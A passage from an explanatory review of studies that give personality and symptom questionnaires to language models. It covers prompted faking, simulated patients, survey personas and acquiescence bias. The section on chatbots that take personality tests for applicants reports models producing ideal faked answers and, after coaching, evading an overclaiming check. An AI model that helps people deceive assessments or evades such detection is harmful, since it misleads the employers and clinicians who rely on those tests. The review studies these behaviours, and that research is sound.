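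Under the private prompt, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism, lower on narcissism, and mostly close to zero on psychopathy. The next table shows the changes from these scores.

| Prompt | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Good impression, job | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven, often from near zero |
| Good impression, court | Smaller falls, a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rises in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
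| Bad impression implied, job | Rose in most models | Rose in some, hardly changed or fell in many |
| Bad impression implied, court | Mixed | Mixed |
| Bad impression explicit, job | Rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models | Large rises in several models |
| Bad impression explicit, court | Smaller but substantial rises | Smaller but substantial rises |

A rise of more than 70 points means that a model went from choosing the dark reaction on fewer than 30% of the items to choosing it on more than 70%. Since the models were able to choose the dark reactions, inability doesn't explain why the implied prompts had weaker effects. Popa and colleagues suggest that those prompts were ambiguous and that safety training may discourage antisocial answers, but they acknowledge that the design can't separate the two explanations.

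GPT-4.1 provides some evidence for the safety explanation. Between 37.4% and 61.1% of its answers were missing or filtered out, particularly under the explicit court prompt, compared with less than 3% for most models. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest rises in the experiment, but these rises come only from the items with usable answers, which may differ from the others.

To check that the shifts were more than chance, Popa and colleagues counted the items on which a model's answer flipped towards the trait ($n_{\text{up}}$) or away from it ($n_{\text{down}}$). They summarized the direction with an index that simplifies to

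$$Q = \frac{n_{\text{up}} - n_{\text{down}}}{n_{\text{up}} + n_{\text{down}} + 1}$$

This index measures how one-sided the flips are and is a poor guide to how many there were. If 300 of 1,000 items flip up and 100 flip down, the score rises by 20 points and *Q* is 0.50. If ten flip up and none flip down, the score rises by only one point, but *Q* is 0.91. Ten flips would all go in the same direction by chance only about once in 500 times. With this many items, a shift can therefore be statistically significant and almost perfectly one-sided while barely changing the score.

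The study used only one wording of each prompt, and its 1,000 items don't make up for that. The researchers didn't try paraphrases because earlier work with TRAIT had found that they made little difference. But the job and court prompts differ in much more than the setting, so the finding that jobs produce larger shifts depends on a few particular texts. The private prompt is also much shorter than the others. A long prompt with nothing at stake, such as a description of a train journey, would have shown how much any story placed before the questions changes the answers.

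### Whose idea of a bad impression?

"Faking bad" is a doubtful name for the restructuring prompt, because a candidate for that post wants to look suitable, and the prompt suggests that a suitable person can hurt employees without much hesitation. In the human research, this would count as faking good for a particular employer, as with the sales applicants whose scores rose most on the traits they thought the job required. Most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores for this job and lowered them for the treatment centre, a pattern that a fixed habit of giving pleasant answers would not produce.

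In the court scenario, a defendant who wants treatment instead of prison needs to look ill, but a habit of manipulating people for personal gain is not an illness. Admitting to it might even persuade the court that he knew what he was doing. A skilled faker would probably claim confusion or distress, which these items don't measure, without trying to raise the Machiavellianism score. This could explain why the implied court prompt had mixed effects. For the same reason, the rises under the explicit court prompt look less like good strategy. The models were told to appear impaired and moved towards dark traits in general, much as volunteers who have only read a list of symptoms claim too many of them.

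People asked to make a good impression don't lower all three traits either. According to PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*, some exaggerate their status and competence, and others exaggerate how cooperative they are. Most models lowered their narcissism scores, which is closer to the cooperative approach. This may be because the job was at a treatment centre, which presumably wants caring staff. How much people exaggerate also depends on the situation. In Rau, Schömann and Grosz (2025), *People “fake-good” on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, 231 participants completed a Big Five inventory honestly and then with instructions to fake, and they exaggerated more for a job than for a date.

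### What the models had to know

Memory of a published test is unlikely to explain Popa and colleagues' results. The models chose reactions to situations instead of rating the familiar statements on a five-point scale. TRAIT was published in 2025, so a recently trained model might have seen some of the situations. But each model answered the same items under every prompt, so remembering them would not explain why its answers changed with the prompt.

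The models had to know which reaction was manipulative or callous, and what a clinic, a court or a restructuring firm would think of it. They could have learned this from novels, news reports and job interview advice as well as from research on the Dark Triad, so it counts as contamination only in a very broad sense.

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 published tests, including the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. The model kept objecting that it was an AI, so Speed asked it to pretend otherwise, and it sometimes explained that it had created a persona from positive human traits. She then asked for a persona built on negative traits and repeated the personality tests. A model tested this way could draw on what it had read about the test items. Speed considered contamination a minor concern,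 partly because many of the tests were hard to find, but that reason is weak for the Big Five Inventory, which several universities have put online.

### Chatbots that take the test for an applicant

What models know about personality tests matters to employers because applicants can paste the questions into a chatbot. Surveys cited in Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment* found that 29% to 38% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to use AI in recruitment assessments. Hogrefe publishes tests and recommends its own products on the same page, but its summary of the experiments is useful.

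In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave job descriptions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, a commercial writing assistant, and asked for ideal answers to two personality tests. One test is easy for people to fake, and the other uses a forced-choice format that makes faking harder. Most of the chatbots did at least as well on the easy test as students who were also trying to fake, and most had more trouble with the forced-choice test. GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of the students on the easy test and 91.8% on the forced-choice one. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, the forced-choice format roughly halved GPT-4's lead over the average student, from about 2.7 standard deviations to 1.4.

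When Phillips and Robie reset the model before every question, its answers matched the job less closely. This fits the results of Salecha and colleagues, whose models gave less flattering answers when items were asked in separate sessions. Hogrefe also describes a later study by Phillips and Robie in which chatbots had difficulty faking integrity. Hogrefe attributes this to the training data, in which integrity presumably comes up less often than conscientiousness. If that is right, chatbots should be best at faking the traits that people write about most. This evidence covers only one trait, though, and integrity items may be harder to answer strategically.

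A later study was less favourable to the chatbots. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both groups tried to look as good as possible for a specific job. ChatGPT did not consistently beat the adults on the traits the job required. This may be because working adults know better than students what employers want, but the studies also used different tests and models.

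The researchers also checked whether the fakers would be caught. They used an impression management scale, like the one Rosse and colleagues gave at the ski resort, and an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks people how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which don't exist. They coached some respondents by telling them that the test contained such checks. Coaching hardly changed the impression management scores of people or ChatGPT, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming enough that it no longer differed meaningfully from that of the human fakers.

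Speed had given GPT-3.5 an overclaiming questionnaire in 2023, and it scored perfectly twice. She stopped using the test because it revealed nothing about the model's tendency to make things up. The two studies used different versions of ChatGPT, but together they suggest that the false claims in the later study came from trying to impress an employer, since models can often recognize invented items. A single warning then made ChatGPT more careful.

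All these comparisons are limited because a hundred runs of one chatbot with the same prompt probably vary much less than the answers of a hundred people. The experiments show how ChatGPT does on average with the researchers' prompt, but an applicant with a better or worse prompt could get quite different results.

### Pairs of equally flattering statements

Forced choice can also limit how much models can make themselves look good, provided that the statements in each pair are about equally desirable. To match them, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate the desirability of all 100 statements 30 times in shuffled order. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.99. As a check, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had rated in an earlier study. The models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings, but this check covered single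 words, not the statements themselves.

The researchers then used an optimization program to choose 30 pairs that included every trait 12 times and every combination of two traits three times. The program first made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible, then reduced the remaining differences. One pair combines "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00 for desirability, and another combines "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03. The models answered each pair on a seven-point scale and also rated the same 60 statements one by one.

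The scoring assumes that each statement has a certain pull on the respondent, which depends on the level of the trait ($\theta$) and on how strongly the statement reflects that trait (*a*). The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two pulls:

$$\eta = \frac{a_R\,\theta_R - a_L\,\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a character has a level of 1 on agreeableness and 0 on emotional stability, and *a* is 1 for both statements. The pull of "Respect others" is then 1 higher than that of "Remain calm under pressure". If the character tries to look good by raising both traits by 1.5, the pulls become 2.5 and 1.5, and the difference is still 1. Both scores would rise on ordinary ratings, but the answer to the pair stays the same.

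The results match this reasoning. Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. With ordinary ratings, all 45 showed a significant shift towards the desirable end, but with the matched pairs only four did. The other 41 shifts may not have been zero, because with 50 characters and a strict correction for the number of tests, a shift has to reach a $d_z$ of roughly 0.5 to be significant. Okada and colleagues regard anything above 0.2 as more than negligible. Some models still shifted noticeably on the matched pairs, but every model shifted much less than on the ratings.

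The drawback of the matched pairs is that their scores often recovered the traits the researchers had assigned to the characters less well than ratings did. Okada and colleagues measured recovery as the correlation between scores and assigned traits under honest instructions. For the matched pairs, the correlation mostly stayed at 0.50 or above, which they consider acceptable. At 0.50, a score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned trait.

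The researchers point out that part of the loss may come from comparing 60 ratings with 30 choices. Another part probably comes from the matching that makes the format resist faking. In each of the 30 pairs, the statements describe either two good qualities or two bad ones. A character who is high on every desirable trait will therefore answer much like one who is average on all of them, unless one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other. The characters' traits were correlated as they are in people, so agreeable characters tended to be conscientious and calm as well, and the pairs hide much of this overall difference between characters. Okada and colleagues recommend ordinary ratings for recovering an assigned character when nothing encourages a model to look good, and matched pairs for auditing or comparing models.

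As with human applicants, the matching may fail when a particular employer prefers one of the two statements. One of the 30 pairs combines "Treat all people equally" with "Complete tasks successfully", both rated 9.00. A candidate for a job cutting staff would have good reason to choose the second. Okada and colleagues told their models only to give a good impression, without naming a job, whereas GPT-4 had a job description when it outscored 91.8% of the students on a forced-choice test. Repeating the 30 pairs with a different job description each time would show how much protection the matching still gives when a model is told what the employer wants.

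## Answers that follow the textbook picture of a trait

Prototype responding means answering a questionnaire as the textbook picture of a trait, group or condition would predict. Descriptions of depression typically include poor sleep, loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness and difficulty concentrating. A model asked to answer as a depressed patient can report all of these symptoms, although many equally ill patients lack some of them. A model can distort its answers this way without aiming to impress anyone, as it might if told to answer for an employer. The textbook picture can also be unflattering, so a model playing a narcissist looks worse the more closely it follows that picture.

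Researchers can't identify prototype responding from one completed form, because some real people do match the textbook picture of a trait. They have to look for it in statistics across many forms.

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which a model is given a description of a person (a persona), answers as that person, and has its answers compared with those of real people. A model answering as itself is harder to study because it is a single respondent with no population to compare it with. It may still follow a prototype, such as the helpful, well-adjusted assistant, and the drift towards desirable scores that Salecha and colleagues found would fit that. But the role-playing studies show how models fill in what they haven't been told about a person, not what the model's own personality is.

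### How a summary makes answers agree

Suppose Anna, Ben, Cara and Dan rate themselves from 1 to 5 on "is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable". Ben talks a lot but avoids company, while Cara is quiet but likes having people around. A model then answers the same two items for each of them, knowing only that Anna is fairly extraverted, Ben and Cara are average, and Dan is fairly introverted.

| Person | Own answer, talkative | Own answer, outgoing | Model's answer, talkative | Model's answer, outgoing |
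|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two items correlate at 0.32 in the people's own answers and at 1 in the model's. The model's answers also vary less, with the standard deviation of "is talkative" falling from 1.58 to 0.71. The model gets everyone's extraversion right but misses the difference between Ben and Cara, which the summary didn't contain.

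To put this more generally, let each answer be the sum of the trait *T* and a remainder *e* that is specific to the person and the item. If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two items is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If two items measure the same trait, with a trait variance of 1 and a remainder variance of 2, their correlation is 0.33. If a model drops three quarters of the remainder variance, leaving 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.67. A broader summary of a person also raises correlations between traits. For example, a model that summarizes somebody as "selfish" will tend to give high answers on both Machiavellianism and narcissism.

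### Correlations between traits

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TRAIT benchmark, reports that Machiavellianism and narcissism correlate at 0.97 in language models, against 0.25 in published studies of people. For psychopathy and narcissism, the correlation is 0.95 in models and 0.50 in people.

The gap is less informative than it looks. The researchers say the correlations come from models they had told to be high or low on a particular trait, and they suspect that these instructions made the correlations so high. They don't specify which models or prompts produced the 0.97. Their paper also lists the average scores of 19 models with no assigned personality, and the two traits correlate at 0.95 across those models. However, three of the 19 are base models without instruction tuning, which scored between about 35% and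 55% on both traits, close to the 50% that random picking would give. Without them, the correlation is 0.78.

Even the correlation of 0.78 was calculated across models, whereas the 0.25 was calculated across people. Training that discourages antisocial answers lowers all three dark traits at once, and models differ in how much of it they have had. In the researchers' main comparison, the instruction-tuned models averaged 9.3% on the dark traits and the base models 27.0%. Differences in this training alone would make the traits rise and fall together across models, even if no model had a textbook picture of a manipulative person. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of prototype responding.

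*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) reports an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played many different people. The correlations were therefore across simulated individuals, which makes them comparable to correlations across real people. Each of 150 personas consisted of four or five random sentences about a person. Another 1,000 used the age, sex, education, occupation and other details of real people who had taken a BBC personality survey. Each persona answered the Big Five Inventory and eight related tests.

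With the random descriptions, the five traits correlated much more strongly in both models' answers than in those of the survey's human respondents. With the demographic personas, the correlations were still higher than in people, but the difference was less clear. The researchers sent every item in a separate request, so the items had only the persona in common. The models couldn't match new answers to earlier ones, as models could when Salecha and colleagues showed them 20 items at once. The two models are now several generations old, and the exact correlations matter less than the finding that a few sentences about a person were enough to make the traits correlate.

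### Patients with every symptom

Depression questionnaires allow a sharper test. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have bothered the respondent over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). One person can score 18 by answering 2 to everything, and another by answering 3 to six items and 0 to the other three. They have the same severity score but quite different symptoms.

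*The Average Patient* (2026) looks at the answers that make up a questionnaire total separately from the total itself. The researchers gave 17 models a one-line persona naming a severity, such as moderate depression, and had them fill in several questionnaires. They compared each model's forms with those of real people who had the same totals. The reference data included 41,714 American adults who took the PHQ-9 in a national health survey.

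| Measure | Real people | The 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" answers on the PHQ-9, totals 15–24 | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Forms reporting all of the first eight PHQ-9 symptoms, or all seven on the GAD-7 anxiety scale | 47–62% | 99–100% |
| Average uncertainty about a single PHQ-9 answer (at most 2 bits) | 1.15–1.51 bits | 0.29–0.73 bits |

In nine human datasets covering depression, anxiety, trauma, eating disorders and other problems, people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as a model's simulated patients did.

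The last row of the table gives entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 2 bits if the four options are equally likely and 0 if one option is certain. Nine items at 0.29 bits each total about 2.6 bits, equivalent to 2^2.6, or about six, equally likely ways of filling in the whole form. The equivalent number is 97 for the least predictable model and between about 1,300 and 12,500 for real people with the same totals. Naming one of four severities in the persona adds at most 2 bits, so the simulated patients had little room to differ.

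The researchers propose an "average-patient hypothesis", that a model gives every symptom the rating that would be usual for someone with that disorder at that severity. On the PHQ-9, this would mean rating every item 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25. The prediction is close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild depression, where the models' median was well above the official range of 5 to 9.

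On questionnaires that include unusual complaints, the models left some of them out, whereas a model that agreed with everything would report every symptom, typical or not. Among real respondents with matching totals on a scale of bodily symptoms, 76% reported fainting spells, compared with 21% for the models. The models also reported hoarding less often than people did, and most other symptoms more often. We would expect this pattern from a respondent who follows the textbook, where fainting is not a leading feature.

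People told to imitate a patient behave differently from models. In one reanalysed study, 39 uninjured students were told that an injury would earn them a tuition deduction they weren't entitled to, and that nobody would find out. They then completed a 20-item questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37. When told to feign, 15 of the 17 models raised both their totals and their use of "extremely", while the students didn't raise their totals.

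This seems to conflict with the coaching experiments, in which fakers tended to claim too many symptoms. Those volunteers were imitating severe disorders they had never experienced, such as schizophrenia, whereas any student has had bad nights and upsetting memories. A model can draw only on the persona and what it has read. With 39 feigners and one type of injury, though, the human evidence in this comparison is limited.

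The researchers tried several remedies on the PHQ-9. Seven models given the one-line persona produced a median of 16% of the variation found in real people. Adding a reminder that people with the same severity differ raised this to 29%, and showing the models five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Larger models did not reliably do better, and none of 52 configurations exceeded 57%.

Adding random noise can make the models' answers as varied as people's, but it doesn't reproduce the pattern in human answers. Among people with the same total score, some symptoms tend to occur together. The models reproduced this pattern less well than a fresh sample of people would, and when the researchers added enough noise to match the variation in human forms, the resemblance nearly vanished. The results also qualify the idea that prototype responding always strengthens correlations, because with the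 total held fixed, the models' symptoms were connected differently from people's, not just more tightly.

Developers test clinical interview tools on these simulated patients. When the patients had symptom profiles copied from real people, they lacked 18.8% of the eight main symptoms. A tool that identified symptoms properly was right 96–98% of the time, compared with 81% for one that reported every symptom as present. When the patients had only a severity label, they lacked almost none of these symptoms, and the two tools could not be told apart.

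### When the group decides the answer

Prototypes of social groups cause a similar problem in simulated opinion surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the age, sex, race, education, region and politics of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured how far a group characteristic determines the answers with the share of variation that lies between groups:

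$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. These are the extreme cases, and the median excess on this survey, across all combinations of question and group, was 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. The same distortion appeared on a survey of values in 63 countries.

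A model can raise the share of variation that group membership explains without exaggerating the difference between groups. Suppose that two equally large groups average 2.2 and 2.8 on a four-point question, which makes the variance between them 0.09. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, group membership explains 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81), or 10% of the variation. If a model keeps the same averages but makes answers within each group nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.25, group membership explains 59%. In Chen and colleagues' data, the models also exaggerated the differences between groups, by a factor of two to four.

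A simulated survey can have these faults and still get the overall result about right. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, the combined answers to the American questions came close to the real distribution. But no model predicted individual people's answers better than a simple table of the most common answer in each demographic group.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a related pattern with much richer personas. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average. The models were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low averages, but their predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the deviations across four datasets. Predicting each question's average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. In three of the datasets, the typical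 spread of the models' answers was 49% to 63% of the human spread. The exception was a set of predictions for an American election survey, where the figure was 99%.

Training a model further on human answers widened the spread of its answers in one dataset from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting how particular people would differ from the average on particular questions.

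### Does a model need to remember the research?

A model could have learned from published studies that neurotic people report more stress and anxiety. A simpler possibility is that it infers this from understanding the questions. Someone who agrees with "I worry a lot" can hardly disagree with "I am often anxious" without contradicting themselves. According to a semantic account of survey answers, much of the correlation between items follows from their meaning, so a reader could predict it without any data about people. If that is true, a model could produce realistic correlations without having seen the studies, and some of the links psychologists report between scales would be facts about language more than discoveries about personality.

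Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tested something close to this. They gave a model each of 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-item Big Five inventory, one person at a time, and asked it to answer nine other questionnaires as that person. These covered stress, anxiety, resilience, coping and similar subjects. The researchers plotted the correlations between scales in the models' answers against those in the participants' own answers. A slope of 1 would mean that the correlations were equally strong in both.

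For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the slope was 1.42, so two scales that correlated at 0.30 in people correlated at roughly 0.43 in the model's answers. Every model tested had a slope above 1. Gemini's slope stayed at 1.42 when each question came in a separate prompt, whereas the shift that Salecha and colleagues found shrank when models saw fewer items at a time. Every prompt included the persona's 20 answers, which were apparently enough to keep Gemini's answers consistent.

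The models' written reasoning suggests that the correlations were inflated because the models first turned the 20 ratings into a short description of the person, such as a sensitive worrier with a pessimistic streak, and then answered from the description. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model produced its answer, so Liu and colleagues also gave models the description without the ratings. The correlations were still inflated. The example of Anna, Ben, Cara and Dan illustrates this process.

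To see whether word meaning could explain the results, the researchers also made predictions with a program that scores how closely two pieces of text are related. Its predictions showed less inflation than the language models' did. The researchers then compared how much weight each method gave to each Big Five trait when predicting the other scales. The similarity program's weights correlated at 0.79 with the weights from people's real answers, while the language models' weights correlated at 0.98.

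These results support part of the semantic account, because a program with no theory of personality recovered much of the pattern of which traits matter for which scales. The language models' advantage over the program could still come from understanding meaning alone, although the researchers conclude that the models relied on something more. The program's similarity scores capture meaning only crudely. "I feel calm" and "I feel nervous", for example, are closely related in topic but opposite in what they imply. A reader who understands both sentences would do better than the program without having read any psychology.

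Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) come closer to testing memory in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires and had 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 predict answers to each questionnaire from answers to another. The smallest models produced weaker correlations than people did, with slopes as low as about 0.5, while most of the larger ones produced stronger correlations. In a check on 50 students with the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing the questionnaires' names barely changed the slope (1.44 with names and 1.50 without), so the model didn't need a test's name to connect it with another.

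Hsu and colleagues also looked for directions in the models' internal activity that distinguish a high scorer from a low scorer on each scale. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the similarities between these directions resembled the human correlations between scales. Controlling for text similarity between items changed this resemblance by less than 0.03 in every model. The untuned version of the largest Qwen model showed little of this internal structure but still inflated the correlations in its answers, so the structure may not cause the inflation.

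Memory of the research may contribute to these answers, but none of this evidence shows that it is necessary. Removing a questionnaire's name leaves its published items in the prompt, and many models can identify a personality survey without being told. Common knowledge could also produce these answers, since novels and advice columns often describe worriers who sleep badly. A better test would use pairs of scales whose correlation in people is surprising, because a model would get these right if it remembered the published results and wrong if it relied on the meaning of the items.

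Liu and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation of the inflation, which is that models filter out noise. People misread items, lose concentration or answer in a passing mood, and these errors weaken the correlations between scales. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scales. Liu and colleagues estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which averaged 0.75 in people and 0.87 in the models. If both had the same true correlations, these averages would predict a slope of 0.87 / 0.75, or about 1.16. Even a model with no noise at all would reach only 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. The measured slope was 1.42. This is a rough check, because reliability varies between scales, but Hsu and colleagues got a similar result with a proper correction. After they adjusted the human correlations for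 measurement error, slopes in the models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39.

Much of what a model leaves out is also stable over time. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations from the average persisted, while the model's predictions explained 5.3%. Those questions were mostly about economic choices and policies, so the share could differ for a personality inventory. Still, Ben's habit of talking a lot and avoiding parties may be as lasting as his average level of extraversion.

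In Liu and colleagues' data, the models that exaggerated the correlations most also predicted individual scores best. Answering from a short summary is a sensible way to guess a stranger's answers, but it produces best guesses, which shouldn't be mistaken for a sample of people.

### What high internal consistency shows

Prototype responding raises Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often cite as evidence that a model has a coherent personality. An earlier study of Google's PaLM models, which Petrov and colleagues set out to follow up, used random personas and found the test answers reliable and valid. Prototype responses contain less information about the person, so the items correlate more strongly, which raises alpha. In the two-item formula, dropping three quarters of the remainder raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67. For an eight-item scale, that takes alpha from 0.80 to 0.94.

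Alpha also depends on how much the respondents differ, and when a model plays the respondents, the experimenter controls that. In Petrov and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reached the usual threshold of 0.70 on all 13 scales with the random descriptions, but on only four with the demographic personas, although the items were the same. Age and occupation probably did little to change the model's answers on most traits, so the items had little variation to share. Neither result is much evidence about a trait of GPT-4.

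When a model answers as itself, the "respondents" used to calculate Cronbach's alpha are usually repeated runs or different prompts. Alpha then measures whether runs that score higher on one item also tend to score higher on the others. If a model gave identical answers every time, alpha would be undefined because there would be no variation between runs, even though the answers were completely stable. If a model switched between a cheerful character and a gloomy one, alpha could be very high because each run would be consistent throughout. Researchers who want evidence of a stable trait need to compare the model's average score across occasions and prompts.

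## Do models answer by the key they know?

Reverse-keyed items guard against respondents who agree with everything. Many models can apply the scoring key on request, and these items also let researchers test whether models use it when simply asked to answer.

A model that recognized the extraversion items and used the key to present an outgoing character would agree with "is talkative" and disagree with "is reserved". It would therefore score high on both the forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the trait score, and the reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. A model that tends to agree, or to pick numbers at the agree end of the scale, would score high on the forward-keyed items and low on the reverse-keyed ones.

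A model can pass this test without knowing any key, because it only needs to understand the two sentences. Failing is more informative, because if the two halves of a scale give very different scores, the key isn't determining the answers, even if the model can describe it.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a 50-item inventory from Goldberg's pool to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They subtracted each model's average score on the reverse-keyed items, after reversal, from its average on the forward-keyed ones. The average difference was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the same inventory online, but it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's difference was larger than 89% of the people's, which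 is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Those models are old, but a 2026 study applied the same idea to 56 newer ones and put it into a formula. It treats the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

$$R_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. $b_i$ is the response bias, the respondent's tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of the item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Reversing an item changes the sign of the trait's contribution but not of the bias.

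Without noise, a respondent with an extraversion level of 4 on a five-point scale and a bias of +1 would answer "is talkative" with 3 + (4 − 3) + 1 = 5. The same respondent would answer "is reserved" with 3 − (4 − 3) + 1 = 3, which stays 3 after reversal. The table compares this respondent with three others.

| Respondent | Trait level | Bias | "Is talkative" | "Is reserved" | Scores after reversal |
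|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing, no bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Outgoing, tends to agree | 4 | +1 | 5 | 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Outgoing, tends to disagree | 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Agrees with everything | 3 | +2 | 5 | 5 | 5 and 1 |

The calculation also works backwards. If $F$ is the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and $V$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then

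$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - V}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + V}{2} - m$$

For the second respondent this gives 3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4 and (5 + 3)/2 − 3 = 1, which are the correct values. The difference that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice the bias, so the bias was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for the other two models.

### Fifty-six models and 21,000 people

The researchers used a 300-item Big Five inventory from Goldberg's pool, with answers from 20,993 people, and a large set of questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed. Of the 56 models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. The researchers presented each item in a fresh chat and switched off the randomness in the output.

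They then compared each respondent's raw average on the forward-keyed items of a trait with the average on the reverse-keyed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with one set agree less with the other, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those who agree more with one set agree more with both, and $\rho$ is positive. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias follows directly:

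$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The formula gives forward–reverse correlations of about 0.62 to 0.80 for models and −0.82 to −0.68 for people. So models that agreed more than others with statements that they were outgoing usually also agreed more with statements that they were not. Random noise pulls both bias percentages towards 50%, so the real gap is probably larger.

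Poor handling of negation doesn't seem to explain this, although many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" or "don't", which language models process unreliably. When the researchers repeated the calculation without those items, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. A questionnaire on impulsiveness, which has a negation in only one of its 30 items, also fits the same pattern as the other instruments.

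Bias also explains why models' scores on some scales look so reliable. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items across models was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Bias alone would produce this pattern. If a ten-item scale has five reverse-keyed items and models differ only in bias, then after reverse-scoring, 20 pairs of items rise and fall together and 25 pairs move in opposite directions, so the average correlation is slightly below zero.

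Across 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, much more consistently in models (*r* = −0.95) than in people (*r* = −0.41). The pattern held in the open models when they could see the preceding items, when the answer options were in reverse order, and when the researchers read the answers from the models' probabilities instead of their text.

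Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, which doesn't fit a simple habit of agreeing with the user. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that similarly found no clear tendency to agree, although models' answers changed with the wording of a question. In people, that tendency is an established effect of about 10%.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

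If a general response tendency shapes models' answers, it should show up in questionnaires about quite different subjects. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*) looked for this in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, values, mental health and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

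The first component captured 47.1% of the variation in the 45 questionnaire scores, and the second captured 12.0%. With 45 scores, the average component captures about 2%. These figures don't describe variation in the answers to individual items. The scores also differ from the usual trait scores, because the researchers weighted the items by the main pattern in the models' own answers instead of using the published keys. Weights chosen this way tend to pick up any response tendency that runs through a whole questionnaire.

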